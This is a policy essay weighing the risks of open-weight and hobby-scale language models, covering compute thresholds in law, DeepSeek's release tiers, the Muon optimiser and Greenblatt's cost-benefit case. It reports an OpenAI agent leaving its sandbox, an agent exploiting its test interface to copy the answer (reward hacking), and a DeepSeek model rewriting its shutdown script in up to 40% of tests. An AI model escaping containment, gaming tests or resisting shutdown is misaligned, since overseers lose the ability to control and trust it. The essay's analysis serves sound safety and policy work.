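The incident supports the view that uncontrolled behaviour arises first at the frontier, but "largest" is the wrong word for where it arose. Two models of similar scale seem to have behaved quite differently. OpenAI's explanation rests on how it trained and tested the model: rewarded cheating, tasks with no safe way to give up, and a huge allowance of reasoning. (The 5% isn't a clean comparison, since it also depends on how many agents ran on each model.)

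One incident can't show that weaker models are safe. OpenAI could search transcripts, but someone running an open-weight agent on a rented server might never notice that it had left its sandbox. A weaker agent may also try to break out and fail, so a lack of incidents could mean only that weaker agents aren't skilled enough to escape. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. If it is right, the second premise will soon no longer hold for near-frontier open-weight models, though it will still hold for the team's chatbot.

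### Does "anyone can build one" justify less oversight?

People's ability to build a language model at home is a weak argument for relaxing oversight of a handful of companies. Supervising those companies can't stop people from building a GPT-2 grade chatbot, but nobody supervises OpenAI to prevent that, and nanochat didn't make the break-in at Hugging Face more or less likely.

A better version of the case concerns downloaded models rather than home-made ones. If downloadable models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, refusals and account bans on a closed model keep a hacking ability from misusers for only about that long. That limits what such safeguards can achieve, but oversight of a frontier developer can also catch bad behaviour during training, when no other developer has the model yet. If abilities do spread within months, frontier developers' choices matter more,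 because they affect what everyone else will soon have.

### Whether safety findings carry over

Small models are more useful for discovering a problem than for ruling one out. The best example in OpenAI's account is reward hacking, in which a system gets its reward in a way its developers didn't intend. About a decade ago, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to keep hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. Language models have since learned to look up answers on public websites or in the version history of code. During its investigation, OpenAI found that an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package had used an unknown flaw in its testing interface to reach the original, then copied it and submitted the copy.

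OpenAI has seen these tricks grow more complex as its models become more capable. So the tendency to cheat carried over from a very simple system to a frontier one, but in a different form. Someone who had studied only the boat could have predicted that later agents would cheat, but a safeguard that kept boats from going in circles would not have stopped the cheating by OpenAI's models.

Negative findings from small models are the least likely to hold for larger ones. A one-billion-parameter agent that never leaves its sandbox may not know how to. The difference between the research model and GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that matching the size isn't enough either. This evidence is indirect, because OpenAI was explaining an incident, not running an experiment on model size.

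A more direct method is to repeat one experiment on models of many sizes, as Dombrowski and colleagues did in their study of refusals. If an effect changes steadily with size, researchers can extend the trend slightly beyond the sizes tested with some confidence. O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering at 6.9 billion parameters, but it needs to be tested at many sizes too, since a much larger model might work out more of what the filter removed.

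### How a speedrun trick reached very large models

At least one training method developed on small models has carried over to much larger ones, which is a serious objection to the claim that small models have no effect on the frontier. The method is Muon, an optimiser, which is the part of a training program that sets how the weights change after each batch of text. Keller Jordan and his collaborators developed it for the NanoGPT speedrun, where training became 35% faster when it replaced AdamW, the standard optimiser, in October 2024.

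Most of a model's weights are arranged in large tables called matrices. AdamW works out a step for each weight separately, while Muon looks at the matrix as a whole. Any proposed change G to a matrix is a combination of independent directions, each with its own strength:

> G = U S V<sup>T</sup>

U and V contain the directions, and S contains the strengths. In practice a few directions are much stronger than the others, so the model learns very little along the rest. Muon replaces G with approximately

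> U V<sup>T</sup>

which gives every direction the same strength. Its developers suspect that the neglected directions are rare but important for learning. Finding U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates the result with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which add less than 1% to the arithmetic.

Muon's developers didn't know at first whether it would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters. *MuonAll* (2025) summarises a later study that made two adjustments to Muon and used it to train a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. According to a blog post by varunneal, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5 then adopted Muon. DeepSeek used it for V4, whose Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 13,000 times as many as the speedrun model.

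All these adopters publish their weights, so it is unclear how much Muon has contributed to the closed frontier. It may have helped open developers more, which would have shortened their lag behind it. Muon is also not better in every situation. It only matched AdamW in the fine-tuning test in *MuonAll*. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) found that with steps of a fixed size, Muon reduced the error quickly for the first 500 steps of a small test and then got stuck at a fairly high level.

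By a rough calculation, one such idea is worth two months of ordinary progress if it makes training 1.35 times as fast at every scale and methods improve sixfold a year anyway. If methods improve threefold a year, it is worth a little over three months. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the gain may disappear in large runs and because researchers had proposed similar methods since 2015, so somebody else might soon have found it. By the same calculation, at the sixfold rate, the 1.5% that Opus 4.8 gained in METR's experiment is worth three days.

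The effect of the university team's recipe on frontier development depends on whether it contains a new idea that works in much larger models. Code that only packages nanochat's methods would give frontier developers nothing new, but a new optimiser could have a more important effect on the frontier than anything people do with the resulting chatbots. Finding out in advance may be impractical, because METR notes that the value of some methods for frontier models may become clear only after millions of dollars have been spent on training compute.

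### Help for defenders and researchers

The break-in at Hugging Face is also the best recent example of an open model helping a defender. Investigators wanted to use AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face instead ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the log never left the company's systems.

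Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own hardware before an attack, but it did not present this as an argument against safeguards on closed models.

The benefits of open models need the same comparison as the risks. A GPT-2 grade chatbot would not have helped defenders. A closed provider could give approved defenders a version without the filters, which would have solved most of the problem, though they would still have had to send their data elsewhere. Because GLM-5.2 is already available, the next open model helps defenders only to the extent that it is better or cheaper to run. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a 27-billion-parameter model would be good enough for a small organisation. Another replied that four of Nvidia's desktop Spark computers could run GLM-5.2, but gave no test results.

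Open models benefit researchers, who can modify them and study how they work inside. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, stress this kind of independent testing, and add that open weights give startups, teachers and governments tools they couldn't otherwise use. Open weights also limit the concentration of power, since a company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but they do so only weakly when the company's own models are far more capable. A hobby-scale model doesn't offset a frontier company's power, and even a very good open model may not if the company keeps its best systems for internal use.

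A downloaded model can still do harm after the frontier has moved on, which weighs against these benefits. A downloaded copy that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon in 2027 could still do so in 2030 unless defences had improved. The argument from the frontier is about where a danger begins, but most of the harm may come later, after the ability has spread.

### Greenblatt's case for tolerating open release

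Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tries to weigh both sides against each other in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025). He considers open models that can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make biological weapons, and compares a world that has them with one in which models this capable are all closed and have good safeguards.

He estimates that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, nearly all from a small chance of a disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thinks the models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic on that scale by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would add 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total requires either an increase closer to 0.3 points or many expected deaths from worse events. He does expect a few extreme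 cases to dominate, and he calls the estimate very uncertain.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, the loss would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. If nothing else mattered, he would consider the releases harmful.

He puts the chance that AI systems take control from humans at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of all people, averaged over the possible outcomes. Open models could reduce this danger by letting safety researchers outside the companies train and examine capable systems, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. Greater awareness might also make it harder for a small group to use AI to seize power. He concludes that these benefits probably outweigh the deaths from misuse.

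The size of his larger risk explains the result. Twenty per cent of 8.2 billion people is 1.64 billion expected deaths, so a year of open release has to reduce that number by only about 0.006% to save 100,000 lives. If someone expected AI to kill 0.1% of people instead, saving the same number of lives would take a reduction of about 1.2%, which is much harder to believe.

But open models could just as easily raise the larger risk by such a small fraction. Greenblatt accepts that they also help outside researchers make AI more capable, which he thinks is probably bad. A net increase of one part in 16,000 would double the expected deaths instead of cancelling them. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so his conclusion rests on a judgement about whether it raises or lowers the risk.

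He lists several developments that would change his mind:

- Models speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help.
- Models speed up research into new biological weapons, instead of only helping amateurs with known ones.
- A release reveals important training methods that leading developers don't already know.
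- Companies give outside safety researchers much better access to closed models, so that open weights add less.

His verdict therefore applies only to a certain range of ability, and models may not stay in that range for long. It also gives little guidance on the first months after he wrote. In 2025 he thought a well-prepared version of o3 had perhaps a 35% chance of being able to help amateurs substantially. In their trial, Hong and colleagues gave novices the leading models of that summer and found at most a modest benefit in the laboratory. This result makes it less likely that models of that generation had reached his threshold, but it doesn't affect his estimate for models that do reach it.

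One reader compared Greenblatt's figure with deaths from past pandemics. The reader estimated that epidemics and pandemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, which would be 2.36 million people at the 2025 population. An extra 100,000 deaths would increase that by 4.24%. The reader didn't know whether that was too high or too low, and Greenblatt replied that more formal estimates based on expert surveys existed but weren't public. The comparison shows that his figure isn't absurd, but it doesn't test the most important step, which is how many people would attempt an attack and how much a model would help them.

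He also assumes that closed models are well guarded and that no earlier open model has passed the threshold. If either assumption is false, an open release adds fewer deaths than he estimates.

Greenblatt won't campaign for these releases, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, but he also thinks that people who worry mainly about losing control of AI shouldn't campaign against them. He rejects opposing early releases to set a precedent, since it would take a lot of resources to fight for a demand that the campaigners may not believe in. He does want developers to remove virology data from training, which he guesses could cut the risk by a factor of two or three, and to support stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

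Özcan and colleagues would act earlier than Greenblatt. They want shared standards with stricter conditions for more capable models, because they fear that one serious misuse could turn the public against open models. Such a backlash would also end the safety research that Greenblatt hopes to protect. Both support precautions such as DNA screening, and they differ mainly on whether release rules are worth a political fight.

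### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple formula makes it possible to compare a recipe, an open model and a frontier advance:

> added risk = extra holders who mean harm × extra chance of success over the best alternative × harm

Suppose the threat is criminals breaking into company networks, and each successful break-in costs the victim $10 million. The "extra holders" are criminals who would use whatever the new step provides, and the chances cover one year. Every number in the table is invented.

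| | Hobby-scale recipe | New best open-weight model | Frontier advance that open models copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra holders who mean harm | 50 | 1,000 | 20 before the copy, 1,000 after |
| Extra chance of success | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harm per success | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Added risk per year | $5,000 | $10 million | $2 million before the copy, $100 million after |

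The recipe comes last by a wide margin because its users could download something better. The new open-weight model reaches many more criminals, but improves only slightly on the previous best download. The frontier advance is a larger improvement, but at first only 20 criminals get past the company's safeguards. After the lag, everyone can get the same ability from an open model.

The ranking depends most on who is responsible for the $100 million in harm, which requires both a frontier company to develop the ability and an open developer to copy it. The table attributes all of it to the frontier advance, assuming the copy wouldn't exist without the original. If open developers would have reached the same ability on the same date by themselves, the frontier company adds only $2 million and the open-weight model ranks first. With these numbers, the frontier advance stays first as long as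 more than 8% of the $100 million depends on it. Distillation suggests that open developers do rely on the frontier to some extent, but Z.ai's direct training in hacking suggests that they can also make progress alone.

The formula also leaves out accidents. No criminal took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so its risk under the formula would be zero. Suppose a frontier company has a 10% chance each year of an internal incident that costs $100 million. This adds $10 million to the frontier column, enough to keep its total slightly above the open-weight model's even without counting any of the copied harm.

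Defensive benefits could also reverse the order. If the new open-weight model helps defenders reduce each of the 1,000 criminals' chances by 0.1 percentage points, its added risk falls to zero. A larger reduction would make the release beneficial overall.

The recipe would add as much risk as the open-weight model only if its chatbots raised a criminal's chance of success by two percentage points over the best downloadable model. This is very unlikely for a general chatbot at GPT-2's level. It is conceivable for a narrow model trained on unpublished dangerous data, or if developers stop publishing the weights of strong models.

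The recipe could more plausibly matter by introducing a new training idea. If the team had invented something as useful as Muon, and it brought the frontier advance and its copies forward by two months, it would add about $17 million in risk, more than the open-weight model adds. Even a one-in-ten chance of this would add $1.7 million, or 340 times the $5,000 in the table. The same idea would also bring forward the benefits of better models, including those for defenders. But the colleague who worries about what people will do with the team's chatbots should first ask whether the code contains a method that larger developers would want.

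## Deciding which models release rules and laws should cover

Lawmakers have mostly decided which models to cover by training compute and, in the United States, by the developer's revenue as well. They use compute mainly for convenience, because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can test what the model does until afterwards.

### Where current laws draw the line

The European Union's AI Act has two levels, the lower of which covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission roughly defined these as models that were trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. Their developers must document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers who release the model under a free and open-source licence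 can skip most of the documentation but not the other two duties.

The upper level covers models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP belongs there. Developers of these models, including open-source developers, must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission can also add a model trained with less compute, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold isn't capable enough to belong there.

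California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and focuses on companies above the same revenue. Illinois's SB 315 also includes a revenue test. Revenue tests spare small developers, but a company's revenue doesn't indicate how dangerous its models are.

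| Line | Cost of that much compute | One billion parameters, 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP | Eight billion parameters, 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose: 10<sup>23</sup> | $208,000 | Below, by a factor of 830 | Above, by a factor of 7 |
| EU, systemic risk: 10<sup>25</sup> | $21 million | Below, by a factor of 83,000 | Below, by a factor of 14 |
| California and New York: 10<sup>26</sup> | $208 million | Below, by a factor of 830,000 | Below, by a factor of 140 |

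The costs use the round figures given earlier. Hobby-scale models fall far below all of these thresholds. A mid-size model trained from scratch may fall below the lower European threshold, depending on the amount of training text.

Near-frontier open-weight models are harder to classify. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took an estimated 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a third of the European threshold for systemic risk, although V3 was one of the best downloadable models in the world. Later open models are much larger, and some have probably crossed that threshold.

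The Commission's guidelines also treat anyone who modifies someone else's model as the provider of the new version if they use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the eight-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, enough to train it on another five trillion tokens at a cost of about $500,000. The $2 fine-tuning run priced earlier is 250,000 times too small to count. Removing a model's refusals takes a run of about that size, so the rule does not cover the modification that matters most for misuse.

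### What a compute threshold misses

As training methods improve, models trained with less compute than a fixed threshold become more capable every year. Suppose a model needs just over 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train today. If the compute needed for the same ability falls sixfold a year, somebody could match that model with less than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2.6 years. If it falls threefold a year, that would take 4.2 years. The new model would be below both European thresholds. The Commission can lower the thresholds, but they would then cover more and more harmless models that happened to use the same amount of compute.

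Distillation creates a second gap, because much of a student model's ability can come from a teacher model whose training compute isn't counted in the student's total. The AI Act does count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but this adds very little. For example, a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to generate the 6.8 billion tokens estimated earlier for Moonshot AI's alleged exchanges with Claude, which is 1.4% of the lower European threshold.

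The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, which has no such clause, so developers would need to check whether the amended text still covers distillation. Even the original clause was aimed at companies, and Alpaca's fine-tuning, at under $600, would have fallen far below the $5 million threshold.

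The third gap is narrow models, where the thresholds already fail on existing models and will fail on future ones. The unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained learned relevant biology with less than a quarter of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and AlphaFold used a thousandth of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but that was also 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. For biological models, a rule based on training data would probably work better than one based on compute.

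The thresholds are still useful for identifying the few companies most likely to develop a new dangerous ability without burdening students, but they are a poor way to decide which model weights are safe to publish.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

A developer can distinguish between models more precisely than a legislature can, because it can test its model before deciding how to release it. In December 2025 Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised DeepSeek, a Chinese company, for publishing the weights of V3.2 without reporting any safety tests. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a new policy that makes publication depend on such tests.

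DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed ones. It does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model with a mediocre average can still lead in one of these fields, as ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out. The table's description of the tiers draws on that article and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

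| Tier | Ability in the field | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the closed frontier | Analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, tests without filters, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
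| L3 | At least equal to the closed frontier | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek refuses to accept. If a model comes too close to one, the company can postpone the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

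Approval for DeepSeek's website and programming interface doesn't carry over to downloaded models, which run without the filters on the company's servers. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) suggests how much those filters can matter. In one test, ChinaTechNews reports, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down in 40% of cases without them and 12% with them. Testing only the hosted service would therefore have understated the rate by a factor of about three. DeepSeek paid for the evaluation but could not revise or veto the findings.

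Accounts of the policy differ on which models must be tested without filters. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and 刘's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026) describe these tests as compulsory for every open-weight candidate, but IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists them only under L2. This matters for modest models, nearly all of which would be L1. A filter could make a model look weak enough for L1 when the downloadable version is not.

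The tests cover what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. 刘 distinguishes a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to from one that deceives them readily. For a downloadable model, this distinction is only somewhat reassuring, since fine-tuning can change the model's tendencies.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, who come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. The company requires the people who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release. Still, the committee makes the final decision, and some of its members have an interest in releasing the product. DeepSeek sets no numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its analyses of the safety margin, so outsiders can't check how large a margin is. 刘 doubts whether companies will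 keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

The Chinese government might eventually turn parts of such a policy into law, but it has given mixed signals. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called both for open source and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance the two.

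Anyone who borrows these tiers will have to decide which tests represent a field. Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.3, for example, would put it in L3 for finding known software weaknesses but in L2 at most for building exploits. The cautious choice is to assign a model the highest tier it reaches on any important test.

### What the lowest tier assumes

The L1 tier is based on how much risk a model adds beyond the best model already available to download, and this reasoning is clearly sound for the university team's chatbot. Small increases in risk add up in L2 instead, where models match or beat the best downloadable model.

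However, some people may not be able to run the best model available for download. If a new model that fits on a consumer graphics card had 80% of Kimi K3's skill in some dangerous task, it would be L1, but it could bring that level of skill to many people who can't run Kimi K3. Thinking Machines considered this kind of change when it evaluated Inkling. A developer could account for it by comparing each model with the best one that runs on the same hardware, as well as the best one overall.

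The tier also depends on how careful other developers are. If a competitor publishes a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, every slightly weaker model immediately moves into L1. Being weaker than the strongest open-weight model would then no longer mean that a model is safe. DeepSeek's requirement of a safety assessment could catch this, provided the assessment has its own fixed standard.

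Like the compute thresholds, DeepSeek's lowest tier therefore lets through more ability over time.

### Releasing in stages

Tiers help a developer decide whether to publish a model's weights, and a staged release helps it decide when. The developer might offer the model through its own service for some months, then give the weights to selected researchers, and finally publish them. Each stage can reveal misuse or faults that the tests missed. But publishing the weights can't be undone, so the earlier stages are worthwhile only if the developer is prepared to stop before publication when they reveal a problem.

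As with GPT-2, delaying a release helps only until others publish something equivalent, so there is no point in delaying a hobby-scale recipe. Holding back a new best open-weight model can give defenders more time to prepare, on top of what they get from the open-weight lag. In the earlier example, offering the model only through a hosted service for three months before releasing its weights would be enough to protect the hospital, unless another developer published an equally capable model first.

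This is a good reason to use tiers and stages together. A developer could publish L1 models immediately, delay L2 models for a fixed period, and keep L3 models on its own servers until it can show a safety margin. Shared standards like those Özcan and colleagues want would also reduce the pressure on each developer to publish before its competitors.

### When limits on building stop working

All these rules apply to developers, and they become less effective as the number of developers grows, because once one developer publishes a model, anyone can download it. Suppose each company able to build a certain model has a 5% chance per year of publishing it against the rules, and that the companies decide independently. With five companies, the chance that at least one publishes it in a given year is 23%. With 50, it is 92%.

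This is the starting point for *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues. They argue that controlling which systems people develop and how these spread becomes less feasible as more people can build them, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses. Society should therefore invest in adaptation, by which they mean reducing the harm that follows from a given ability at a given level of spread. They divide the possible measures into three kinds:

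- **Avoiding the harmful use.** Companies that make synthetic DNA can check their customers and refuse dangerous orders.
- **Defending against it.** Software companies can find flaws earlier, and hospitals can install updates faster.
- **Remedying the damage.** A company with good backups can recover from an attack that it failed to stop.

Unlike a release rule, these measures work no matter who trained the model. DNA screening is equally useful against someone who used a closed model, a stolen access key, a downloaded model or no AI at all. The measures also don't require anyone to predict which model will be dangerous.

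Adaptation takes time, and some harms may have no adequate defence, as Pilz and colleagues feared for toxic agents. It also shifts the burden to hospitals, schools and others who had no part in creating the risk. Limits on building models give people time to adapt by delaying the spread of an ability, but the delay is valuable only if people use it to prepare. How to divide effort between limits and adaptation depends on the class of model. Nobody can stop people from building hobby-scale models, so society has to adapt to whatever risk they pose. A handful of companies still decide which near-frontier open-weight models get published, and rules can influence those companies.

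### What each option costs people who mean no harm

| Option | Students | Researchers | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP or above | Nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, unless a developer withdraws a model they use |
| Rules that reach hobby-scale models | Paperwork that may cost more than the training | Delays to ordinary experiments | Legal advice for very simple products |
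| Keeping the strongest weights private | Little, since few can run them | No access to the inside of the best models | A choice between older models and sending data to a provider |
| Staged release | A wait | A wait, unless the developer selects them for early access | A wait, while larger firms may get access sooner |
| Limits on publishing recipes | The loss of good teaching material | Results that are harder to reproduce | Paying again for experiments that others have done |
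| Adaptation | Little | Extra checks, for example on DNA orders | Spending on security |

Rules would be least worthwhile for hobby-scale models. If registering a model took 40 hours of work at $50 an hour, it would cost $2,000, eight times as much as the team's training run, and anyone planning misuse would not register. A worst-case evaluation like OpenAI's would cost even more. Even the cheap biology test described earlier is worth requiring only if there is reason to expect a bad result.

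Keeping the weights of strong models private has more serious drawbacks, but it also prevents more harm. ChinaTechNews notes that under DeepSeek's policy, users abroad who want to run a model on their own machines might have to rely on earlier or lower-risk ones. A clinic with patient records could have to do without the best model altogether. A developer can reduce these drawbacks by giving outside researchers supervised access and publishing the weights once defences have improved.

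### Questions for someone about to publish a recipe or tool

The order below puts the questions that could stop a release before those that only affect how to carry it out.

1. **Does it include dangerous data that isn't public, or is it built for biological data?** If so, ask specialists before publishing anything, however small the model is.
2. **What is the most capable model that somebody could sensibly train with it?** Judge the recipe by that model and not by the default settings.
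3. **Could the people you are worried about download something at least as useful and run it on hardware they can get?** If they could, the recipe adds little to misuse. If they couldn't, test the model without refusals or filters.
4. **Does it contain a training method that might work in much larger models?** For most hobby-scale projects, this is the likeliest way to affect the frontier. If the answer is yes, ask someone with experience of large training runs before publishing.
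5. **Does it let people train models who couldn't do so before?** This matters only if the third question left some doubt. A small trial with novices would give a better answer than the authors' impressions.
6. **Do any legal duties apply?** Multiply parameters by tokens by six, for the largest run you plan to carry out yourself. Below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the European thresholds are unlikely to matter, and the American ones are a thousand times higher.
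7. **Can you remove a remaining risk cheaply?** You could make filtered training data the default, leave out one component, or publish the results some time before the code.
8. **When will you check again?** Write down the date, the models you compared yours with and the result that would change your mind. The team's recipe should get its next check within a year, or sooner if developers stop publishing strong weights.
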